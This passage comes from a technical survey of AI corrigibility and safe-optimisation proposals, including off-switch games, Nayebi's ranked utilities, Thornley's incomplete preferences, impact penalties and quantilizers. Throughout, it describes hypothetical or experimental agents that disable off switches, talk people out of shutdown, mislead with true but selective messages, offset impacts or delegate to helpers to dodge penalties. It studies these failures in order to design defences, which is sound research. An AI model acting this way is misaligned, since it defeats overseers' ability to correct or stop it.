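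Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about an agent that is unsure how to satisfy people and is supposed to learn from their complaints. If its programmers defined satisfaction as an internal feeling, the agent might study whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about the definition.

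Even with correct probabilities and a perfectly rational person, the robot may not wait if each side knows something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues studied this case in 2025 in a partially observable version of the game. According to Nayebi, they found that giving the person more information can reduce the robot's incentive to wait, because the person learns something from the robot's waiting.

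In an example with invented figures, the robot knows whether its load is light or heavy, and the person knows whether the floor is dry or wet. All four combinations are equally likely, and not crossing the floor is worth 0.

| Value of crossing | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Light load | 2 | 2 |
| Heavy load | 1 | −5 |

If the robot always asks, a person who sees a wet floor can't tell which load it carries. Crossing is then worth −1.5 on average, so the person refuses, and they lose the light deliveries too. This plan averages 0.75 for the two of them. Their best plan averages 1.25 and has the robot cross without asking when the load is light and ask only when it is heavy, so it bypasses the switch half the time. If the person knew nothing about the floor, the robot would never need to bypass them. It could ask with a light load and switch itself off with a heavy one, for an average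 of 1, and no arrangement would do better.

A robot that could tell the person about its load would avoid the problem, but people and machines can't always share everything relevant. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask, while the person chooses between trusting it and checking. The off-switch game is the special case in which the person always checks and can only permit the action or shut the AI down. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides and a penalty for each question. In one of its cases, an AI that asks about every proposal does worse than one that asks only about the doubtful ones, because the person can't learn from a request whether the proposal is doubtful and has to either let bad proposals through or stop good ones too.

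To play this game, LeCun's agent would need several candidate cost functions with a probability for each, and "ask" as one of its actions. Its planner could handle both. The reference condition is the most likely to fail, because the switch protects people only if one of the candidate cost functions describes what they care about. Bengio's guardrail has the same weakness but is more cautious, because it relies on the most pessimistic plausible theory. A brain-like system has a single learned valence for each thought, which may not record how uncertain the system is.

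### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi's five ranked utilities take a more direct route, because they make deference valuable in itself. The agent plays the partially observable off-switch game and can also send the person messages. It maximises a weighted sum of the five utilities, or heads:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

| Head | What it scores | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | −1 or +1 | 10 |
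| U₂, switch access | Any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 if any is false | −1 or +1 | 6 |
| U₄, caution | An impact penalty | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| U₅, task | Ordinary usefulness | −B to B | 1 |

The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅, and the gaps between them must be large enough:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

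α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) × α₅

Here c_min is the smallest nonzero penalty that U₄ can give. It must be bounded away from zero, or the utility of the task could outweigh the penalty for a very small impact.

Nayebi proves that the best policy for one round is then to wait for approval, leave the switch working, tell the truth and minimize impact, and to pursue the task only within those limits. The proof takes any policy that breaks a rule and shows that a corrected copy scores higher. With the example weights and B = 1, an agent that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task, while an agent that acts without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. The result doesn't depend on how sensible the person is, so it avoids the difficulties with fallible people and private information.

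The agent's margins of safety show how much error this argument can tolerate. If c_min is −0.5, they are:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 20 − 12 − 5 − 2 = 1

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 12 − 5 − 2 = 5

Δ₃ = |c_min| × α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5

The constant C in Nayebi's bound is 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃ = 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2, so the probability of a safety failure is at most 3.2 × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). To keep this bound below 1% with a perfect planner (ε_ctrl = 0), the learned utility must never be wrong by more than about 0.0008, on a scale that runs from −29 to 17. Multiplying all the weights by 100 wouldn't help, because it would also multiply the errors of the heads.

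The theorem in Nayebi's paper needs a limit on the largest error in any possible history, which is a demanding requirement. The abstract makes it sound easier by describing the heads as learned to a certain mean-squared error, but a low average error doesn't limit the largest one, as Tian and colleagues' wall task showed.

The agent must also ask for approval before every action, because U₁ scores any unapproved action at −1. The simulated cars in the parking experiments chose a new block of actions every 0.2 seconds, so a person would have to approve five blocks a second. Designers could let one approval cover a whole plan, but then the person would have to judge a longer, more complicated proposal. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance, and constant requests for approval are an example.

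An agent that always asks also reveals nothing by asking, so the person has to rely on its messages. U₃ requires these messages to be true but doesn't require them to be complete, so the agent sends whichever true message best serves its task. Nayebi relies on U₄ to penalise true statements that mislead people into something irreversible, which works only if U₄ can recognise such cases.

Corrigibility doesn't make the agent beneficial. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The agent asks for permission, gets it and does harm. Carey and Everitt's earlier results guarantee that the agent does no net harm if the person is vigilant, switching it off whenever that looks better, and if shutdown does no harm on average.

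Nayebi's proposal would fit naturally into LeCun's design, whose cost is already a weighted sum of separate terms. Engineers would have to freeze the weights, because otherwise the configurator could close the gaps between them. The deference term, U₁, doesn't require finding any concept in the latent state, since it depends only on whether the agent asked. The truthfulness term fails on the problem of reference, because someone has to compute whether a statement matches the world, and Nayebi's proof assumes a formal language in which this is already settled.

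A verifier scheme could replace U₁ with a gate that blocks every unapproved action, and include switch access in the specification. In a brain-like system, the heads would serve only as rewards, and the agent might follow learned values that differ from them, which would make ε_ctrl large.

### Many rounds

Real agents act more than once, and Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds. The agent maximises a discounted sum, in which each round counts γ times as much as the one before. The proof needs every margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds by breaking a rule now:

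Δ > 2 × B_max × γ / (1 − γ)

B_max is the largest possible score in one round, α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. This condition turns out to be extremely restrictive:

1. The margin Δ₃ is less than α₄, because |c_min| is at most 1.
2. B_max is more than 4α₄, because α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄.
3. So α₄ must be more than 8α₄ × γ / (1 − γ), which means that γ must be below 1/9.

An agent with a discount factor γ of 1/9 values a reward two rounds away at 1/81 of an immediate one. Engineers usually choose discount factors close to 1. With the example weights, B_max is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ would have to be below 0.9%.

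Nayebi's appendix gives the limit as 1/3 when c_min is −1. Nayebi gets this figure by raising α₄, but the three weights above α₄ then have to rise too, and they also count towards B_max. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Scaling all the rewards down would shrink the margins just as much, and clipping only the task reward wouldn't help, since the limit of 1/9 holds even if that reward is negligible. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, keeps the same condition on the margins, so the limit still applies.

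The guarantee is weak even below that limit. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary for general readers, Nayebi writes that the failure probability grows linearly rather than exponentially. The bound is linear in the size of the errors, but it also contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. With γ = 0.1, five rounds multiply the bound by 11,111.

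Two further results add little. The first concerns a measure of lost control that runs from 0 to 1, but it still allows a 99.6% chance that the measure exceeds 0.9 over 100 rounds. The second is meant to guarantee a net benefit to people. It requires the task utility, averaged over safe histories, to always equal its maximum possible value, and even then it holds only if there is no error.

A reader of the summary doubted that an agent could maximise a strict ranking of goals under uncertainty. If the first goal is uncertain, the agent can nearly always make it slightly more likely, so it would never get to the second. Someone, apparently Nayebi, replied that the four safety heads test only a single step, so waiting satisfies U₁ whatever happens later, and only the task requires looking ahead. The reader accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that plans ahead for its task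 while judging safety only one step at a time.

An explicit objective module would make this easier. LeCun's planner could apply the safety heads to each step separately and use long-range predictions only for the task, as long as engineers capped the task's total. The one-round theorem should then apply in every round. With the example weights, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 rounds would be at most 3,200 times the error. This is a poor bound, but it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

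Nayebi's theorem assumes that any new agents the agent creates are safe, because it defines creating an agent as an action that copies all five utilities. This meets Soares and colleagues' fourth criterion in theory, but engineers would still have to recognise every time the agent creates another agent, including when it writes ordinary software for a fleet of machines.

### Agents that someone has modified

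An attacker could also overwrite the five utilities, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every modified agent, whether it will ever resist shutdown. For any piece of software, someone could build an agent that runs it, does nothing else in the meantime, and disables its own off switch if the software ever finishes. A program that could decide whether every such agent is safe could also decide whether any piece of software will finish. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve for all software. Adding a method of oversight such as debate between AI systems doesn't remove the obstacle.

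The proof rules out only a verifier that gives the right answer for every agent over unlimited time. A verifier that rejects whatever it can't prove safe doesn't have to meet that standard, though it will reject some harmless agents, as it does harmless plans. Engineers can also limit themselves to agents that are easy to verify.

Nayebi makes an exception for checks that cover only a fixed number of steps. The checker can then simulate the agent repeatedly and count violations, and the work grows at a manageable rate. A company can even reveal whether its agent passed without revealing how the agent works. But Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within those steps, whereas the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 25%, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass.

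A stricter test is possible but takes more work. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Of the three designs, verifier schemes are best suited to this test because they already have a world model in which to run the agent. The persistence condition fails because an agent can behave well for the whole test and break the rules one step later.

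### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for less than Soares and colleagues. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise be competent. Thornley then uses a theorem to show why even this is difficult. In Thorstad's account of the theorem, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

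Most of the assumptions are standard, such as transitive preferences and planning by working backwards from later choices. An assumption more specific to the shutdown problem is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows. Utilities such as Nayebi's U₂ violate this assumption because they score the interference itself.

Thorstad draws a different distinction, between what an agent prefers before a request and what it prefers afterward. The example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it than not, but its preference changes when it is asked to drop it, and it does. An agent might similarly prefer to carry on until someone tells it to stop. It would then obey the request, but if it foresaw the request, it might still try to avoid hearing it.

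Thornley proposes giving up the completeness axiom, so that the agent has preferences only between futures of the same length. For example, it prefers ten deliveries to nine if it shuts down late, and two to one if it shuts down early, but has no preference between an early shutdown with two deliveries and a late one with ten.

A gap in preferences differs from indifference. If an agent were indifferent between those two futures, adding a third delivery before the early shutdown would give it a reason to seek that shutdown. An agent with a preference gap would still have no preference after this improvement. Designers therefore don't have to balance the two cases exactly, which utility indifference requires.

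Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button is pressed early. Blocking the button would reduce this chance to 10%, but would mean one fewer delivery whether or not the button is pressed early.

| | Deliveries if shut down early | Deliveries if shut down late | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Block it | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent compares blocking with not blocking separately for early shutdown and for late shutdown. It finds blocking worse in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. If one option were better in one case and worse in the other, the agent would need a further rule, such as giving each shutdown time a fixed weight regardless of how likely it is.

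Thornley's method relies on the agent having to give up something it values to resist shutdown. If it could block the button without giving anything up, it would have no reason not to. The method also seems to share the main fault of utility indifference, because an agent that ignores the chance of an early shutdown won't give up anything to make its helpers obey one.

LeCun's planner could predict a cost for each possible shutdown time and compare plans separately for each one, although it would no longer minimise a single expected cost. The access and counterfactual conditions would be easy to meet, but the persistence condition again fails. A verifier could only forbid plans that interfere with the button, and could not give the agent the required gap in its preferences.

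Thornley's proposal is more promising for brain-like systems than the others, because Thornley and colleagues have turned it into a reward function and used it to train small agents in grid worlds. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing futures of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random and to do well within each one. Control remains the weak point, because the learned preferences may still generalise wrongly.

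### Obedience before everything else

Benavoli and colleagues also argue for allowing incomplete preferences, but mainly in the people an AI learns from. Companies that train language models usually make people choose the better of two answers, even when those people can't compare them. They may then choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat this as irrationality. This is dangerous because, as the off-switch game shows, a robot has less reason to defer to someone whose decisions look unreliable. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this mistake.

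For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose non-Archimedean utilities, which allow one thing to matter infinitely more than another. They start with an agent that adds a value for obeying to a value for the task, so if obeying is worth 100 and the task is worth 150, the agent ignores the instruction. In their alternative, the agent compares obedience first and looks at the task only to break ties, so no task is valuable enough to justify ignoring the instruction. Obeying means shutting down after "shut down" and staying on after "stay on". They acknowledge that such utilities would be hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

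This priority alone doesn't stop the agent from influencing the instruction. The agent obeys equally well whether it is told to shut down or to stay on, but it does better on its task if it stays on, so it has a reason to talk people out of shutting it down. Designers would also have to add safeguards against manipulation, such as Nayebi's heads for truthfulness and switch access, and rank them above the task.

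Giving obedience infinite priority also causes a problem when obedience is uncertain. An agent that could raise its chance of obeying from 99.90% to 99.91% by spending all day testing its off switch would have to do so. Soares and colleagues worried about this kind of endless checking. A threshold would solve the problem, because any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of obeying would count as good enough, and the agent would choose among those plans by how well they accomplish the task.

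A verifier already checks whether a system meets a specification, so programmers could write one that says "after a shutdown command, the machine stops within two seconds with probability at least 99.9%". LeCun's planner could apply the same rule as a hard constraint. In both designs, the rule is only as good as the world model's predictions about the off switch. A brain-like system couldn't enforce the rule through reward, because its learned valence puts every consideration on one scale, and a large enough attraction can outweigh obedience.

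## Which proposals for limiting side effects and optimisation could be applied again?

An off switch helps only if someone notices the danger in time. Other proposals try to limit the damage an agent does before anyone notices, including damage its designers didn't foresee. Impact penalties lower the agent's score for changing the world too much, while quantilizers and aspiration-based agents search less hard for the best-scoring plan. LeCun's planner could use all of these methods, because it can predict the results of many plans and of doing nothing. Verifier schemes could enforce some of them as limits, and brain-like systems could use them mainly as extra rewards.

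### Attainable utility preservation

Designers often correct an objective after seeing what goes wrong, but by then a factory robot may already have wrecked expensive equipment. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore proposes that an agent should preserve its ability to pursue the right objective, even though nobody has specified it yet. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them. Wrecking the equipment would make many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one.

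Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's score for taking action a in state s as:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (1/N) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and N is the number of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The designers choose λ, the strength of the penalty. Here is an example with two plans and two auxiliary goals:

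| | Reward | Changes on the two goals | Average change | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 6 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 8.75 |
| Plan B | 8 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 7 | 7.75 |

The agent chooses B at λ = 1 and A at λ = 0.25, and its choice switches at λ = 0.5. The formula doesn't determine the right λ, but designers can start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful.

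Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that AUP later generalised. It considers every possible state s of the environment and averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each one:

d = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(s′; s) − R(s_now; s), 0)

Here R(x; s) is how easily the agent can reach s from x (1 if it is already there, 0 if it can't get there), s_now is the current state, and s′ is a baseline state. Suppose there are 100 states. Pushing a box into a corner puts 30 of them out of reach, and pushing it sideways puts 5 out of reach, so the penalties are 0.30 and 0.05. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, may give the maximum penalty in both cases. It would also give the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

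Relative reachability penalises an agent only for losing abilities, while AUP also penalises it for gaining them. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding it preserves abilities the agent would otherwise lose. AUP counts those preserved abilities as gains.

### Compared with what?

If the baseline is the agent's starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, so it has reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. With this baseline, both AUP and relative reachability made the agent take the sushi off the belt.

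Designers could instead compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This leads to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to reduce its measured impact. For example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so leaving it intact counts as an impact, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

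The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives a penalty for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it. However, comparing only the next moment misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes its fall.

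The off switch shows how large this error can be. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch before it shuts down. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so it appears to lose only 1 by waiting. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, staying on forever is worth 250. A planner can compare the predicted results of disabling the switch and then doing nothing with those of only doing nothing. The agent stays on in the first case and shuts down in the second, so the difference is the full 250.

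Turner and colleagues tested this in five small gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. The planners had perfect models and looked nine steps ahead. In the table, "trained" means an agent that learned from the AUP reward without a model.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP, trained | AUP, planner | Planner, starting-state baseline | Planner, never-acted baseline | Planner, losses only | Relative reachability |
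|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a pacing person | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off switch | fails | fails | passes | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
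| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |

Only the full AUP planner passed every test. The trained agent had the same penalty but disabled the off switch, and this difference is the clearest evidence that a world model makes an old proposal work better. Relative reachability failed two tests in this table because it used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. When Krakovna and colleagues later combined it with the stepwise baseline, it avoided taking the sushi, putting the vase back and trapping the box, as AUP did. So in these tests the baseline matters more than which of the two measures is used.

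### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, so a world with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs only one learned value function per auxiliary goal. Still, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a harder test, said that both methods needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds.

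SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move or die. It has billions of possible states. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, but changes to the fragile green patterns don't affect its reward. Researchers measure side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

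In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress the game screen into one number and used that number as the goal's reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | higher |
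| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the tasks where only the agent changes the environment. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this cruder penalty wandered about and usually got no reward. AUP has the advantage of penalising changes only lightly if the agent can easily reverse them, such as moving a crate.

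These were good results for their time, but the researchers tested the agents on levels they had trained on. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Raising λ moderately made the agent more cautious, and raising it further stopped it from moving at all. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked poorly, although extra goals had helped in the gridworlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

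### Newer tests

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the choice of λ by adjusting it while the agent runs:

new λ = old λ + η × (violation − α)

Here "violation" is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of violations the designers will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 10%, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean action lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when there are nine clean actions for every violation.

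They tried this on a language model playing text adventures that contain moral choices. Five weaker models scored every available action for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The penalty was the total difference between an action's scores and those of the least harmful action available. In one game, with a 10% target, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2% and the agent kept 76% of its reward. In another, with a 15% target, they fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no apparent loss of reward. This method doesn't need a world model, so developers could use it with today's language models. But the penalty depends entirely on the weaker models' judgments, because it doesn't predict how each action would affect the agent's future options.

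Overman and Bayati also used AUP's own penalty in a gridworld where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. In runs of 70 steps, the agent with an adjustable λ did less harm in summer than one with a fixed λ (61 against 88). In winter it explored nearly twice as many squares but did more harm (55 against 19). When there are no violations, λ keeps falling until they start again, so the agent tends to cause as much harm as the target allows. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, which it would have to observe before it could respond.

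As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested AUP or relative reachability in a learned latent world model. The nearest experiment is in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), where a planner predicts what will happen over three steps if it acts once and then does nothing, and rejects actions whose predicted results are unsafe. The tests used artificial systems of 10 or 20 linked variables. Madapathi measures violations on a scale where 0 is the rate for a planner with the true model and 1 is the rate for a planner that assumes its actions change nothing.

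| Variables used by the same causal model | 10-variable systems | 20-variable systems |
|---|---|---|
| The observed variables | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The latent version did badly because setting one latent variable didn't correspond to setting the intended real one. When the planner instead imposed each action's direct effect on the observed variables, the latent model's score in the smaller systems improved to 0.34. An impact penalty in LeCun's design could have a similar problem. The penalty depends on the difference between acting and doing nothing, and a latent model may get that difference wrong even if it usually predicts the next state well.

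Researchers are trying to improve this comparison. *DWM* (2026) separates the effects of an agent's actions from other changes in the world. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains a model to compare the result of the action taken with the result of an alternative. This improved planning in the environments tested. Madapathi found no such benefit from counterfactual data for models without a causal structure, so the benefit may depend on the type of model or task.

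### Ways around an impact penalty

Doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel leads to a crash. If side effects are measured against doing nothing, the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Designers could use "keep following the road" as the baseline, but they would need a different baseline for every kind of task.

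An agent could also avoid the penalty by delegating. Suppose building a helper would raise what the agent could achieve on an auxiliary goal from 10 to 50, for a penalty of 40 before scaling. The agent could program the helper to refuse any request that isn't part of the main task. The agent's own score would then stay at 10, and it would incur no penalty despite having built a powerful machine. From then on, the helper's work counts as something that would happen even if the agent did nothing. Utility indifference has a similar fault, since it gives an agent no reason to make the machines it builds safe. Turner and colleagues also point out that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary values.

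*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent imagine several value functions and, using the stepwise baseline, penalises only the negative changes, so the agent remains free to make improvements. But the AUP planner that counted only losses disabled its off switch, so a design of this kind would need a separate safeguard for shutdown.

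### Where an impact penalty would fit

LeCun's planner could compute the penalty by running each candidate plan through the world model, followed by a period of inaction, and comparing the result with inaction from the start. It would also need a critic for each auxiliary goal. The penalty would be a small difference between two large estimates. If each estimate is about 250 and may be off by 1%, the difference may be off by as much as 5, which could hide a real change of 3. Errors common to both estimates would cancel, but the planner's search would tend to find plans whose errors don't cancel. In reactive mode, the system would not compute the penalty.

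A verifier could set a maximum impact and reject any plan that exceeds it. With a small written model, such as the landing with ten positions, it could calculate relative reachability exactly. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a fixed limit because some tasks require irreversible changes. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against irreversible actions would forbid it however much people wanted one. With a fixed limit, owners would have to set a separate value for each task.

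In a brain-like system, attainable utility preservation (AUP) would be part of the reward function, as in SafeLife. The agent could still make serious mistakes while learning, and it might disable its off switch, as the trained agent did in the gridworld. Thought assessors would need changes before they could serve as the auxiliary value functions, because they predict which signals will follow a thought rather than the maximum reward the agent could achieve.

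### Quantilizers

In MIRI's example, an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market doesn't care whether it causes a crash. An impact penalty tries to measure the crash. A quantilizer instead makes extreme plans unlikely, without having to recognise what is wrong with them. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that competent people make.
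2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best fraction q, measured by probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the trusted distribution.

A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so expected harm can rise by at most the same factor. If the trusted distribution leads to a disaster with probability 10⁻⁶ and q is 0.01, the quantilizer leads to one with probability at most 10⁻⁴. The bound holds even if the utility function ranks every disastrous action at the top, in which case a maximiser would be certain to cause a disaster.

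Designers still have to choose q. Suppose that a disaster costs 10,000 points, so its expected cost under the trusted distribution is 0.01:

| q | Average task score | Highest expected cost of disaster | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the distribution) | 3 | 0.01 | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

A q of 0.01 gives the best guarantee here, but finding it required estimating the harm that the utility function leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open problem how a quantilizer could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience.

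*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the utility function is wrong. The guarantee holds when the function overlooks harms, as long as any benefits it overlooks are limited. If the function can be wrong in both directions without limit, only copying the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving each agent a flawed objective and a set of human demonstrations. For example, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its objective rewarded leaning forwards, so an ordinary maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. An agent that copied all the demonstrations was much worse at hopping than the quantilizer with q = 0.01, but somewhat better than the quantilizers at pinball and at driving a car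 out of a valley. Each quantilizer was a network trained on the best demonstrations, so it only approximated the distribution that the bound applies to.

### Finding a distribution to trust

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. In LeCun's design, the policy network that proposes actions could supply one, if it has learned from safe human demonstrations. Random actions would be a poor choice, because an arm holding a knife isn't safe when it moves at random.

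A single round of the cross-entropy method resembles a quantilizer, because it keeps only the best-scoring plans. But planners run several rounds, and ten exact quantilizers in a row, each choosing from the previous one's best tenth, could make an action up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. A planner would have to stop after one round to keep the original tenfold bound. Carey notes that other researchers independently arrived at a form of quantilization for planning with a learned world model, so the combination is practical.

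Language models offer another source. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was under the model alone, so N = 100 gives the same bound as q = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that as N grows, the chosen answers become less typical and may exploit errors in the reward model, so it lowers the scores of atypical answers. Either method can prevent disasters only if the language model's ordinary output is already safe enough, which isn't the case for a model that has learned a bad goal.

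Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly is probably not worthwhile, because it restricts harmless plans as much as dangerous ones. It describes limiting the time horizon used in training as a way to avoid long-range scheming without hurting short-range performance. LeCun's planner has an explicit horizon that engineers could shorten, but they would also have to restrict the critic, which estimates costs beyond that horizon.

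### How repeated choices erode the bound

A risk of 10⁻⁴ per action adds up to almost 10% over 1,000 independent actions, whereas the trusted distribution would have had a risk of only 0.1% over the same number of actions.

A quantilizer that chooses each action separately can increase the probability of a disaster by more when the disaster requires several actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.01 under the trusted distribution, so that the whole sequence has a probability of 10⁻⁶. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can make all three actions certain, which makes the disaster certain too.

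To avoid this, the quantilizer has to choose a whole policy at once, as Carey's analysis assumes, and follow it to the end. LeCun's planner suits this because it can score long sequences before acting, whereas a trained policy could only imitate sequences that scored well in the past. However, the planner normally makes a new plan after every few actions, and each new choice weakens the bound. If it doesn't replan, it can't respond well to surprises. Choosing once from the best 1% of plans for a whole year's work also improves on the trusted distribution much less than choosing from the best 1% every minute.

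A verifier could limit the harms that people know how to specify, while a quantilizer working alongside it reduces the risk from other harms through random selection. Brain-like systems are less suitable for quantilization because they consider thoughts one at a time and accept those with a positive valence. Designers would have to add both the trusted distribution and the random choice, and the distribution would have to remain trustworthy as the system learned.

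### Satisficing and aspirations

A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a threshold. It doesn't need to find the best plan, but it can still choose it. If the threshold is 100 deliveries and the first acceptable plan it finds takes over every vehicle in the city to make a million, it can choose that plan. Uncertainty can also bring maximisation back, because an agent that wants to be as sure as possible of making 100 deliveries has reason to acquire spare vehicles and stop people from interfering.

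*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a more precise alternative. People give the agent an aspiration, a set of acceptable results measured on one or more scales. In the paper's example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, and buying more is no better. The agent has to keep its expected totals within the set, and it never combines them into one number to maximise.

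The aspiration-based algorithm requires a world model that lists the possible states and the probability of each result. It first uses a few reference policies to estimate which totals are achievable from each state. It then mixes actions so that the expected total stays within the aspiration, and after each action it passes an adjusted aspiration to the next state.

For instance, suppose a delivery robot's aspiration is an expected total of 4 deliveries. Its next move is equally likely to lead to a busy street, where it could make between 0 and 4, or to an empty one, where it could make between 0 and 12. The average range is 0 to 8, so its aspiration is halfway up. The algorithm then aims for halfway in either street, which means 2 deliveries in the busy one and 6 in the empty one, still averaging 4. When things go badly, the robot lowers its aim instead of taking extreme measures to catch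 up.

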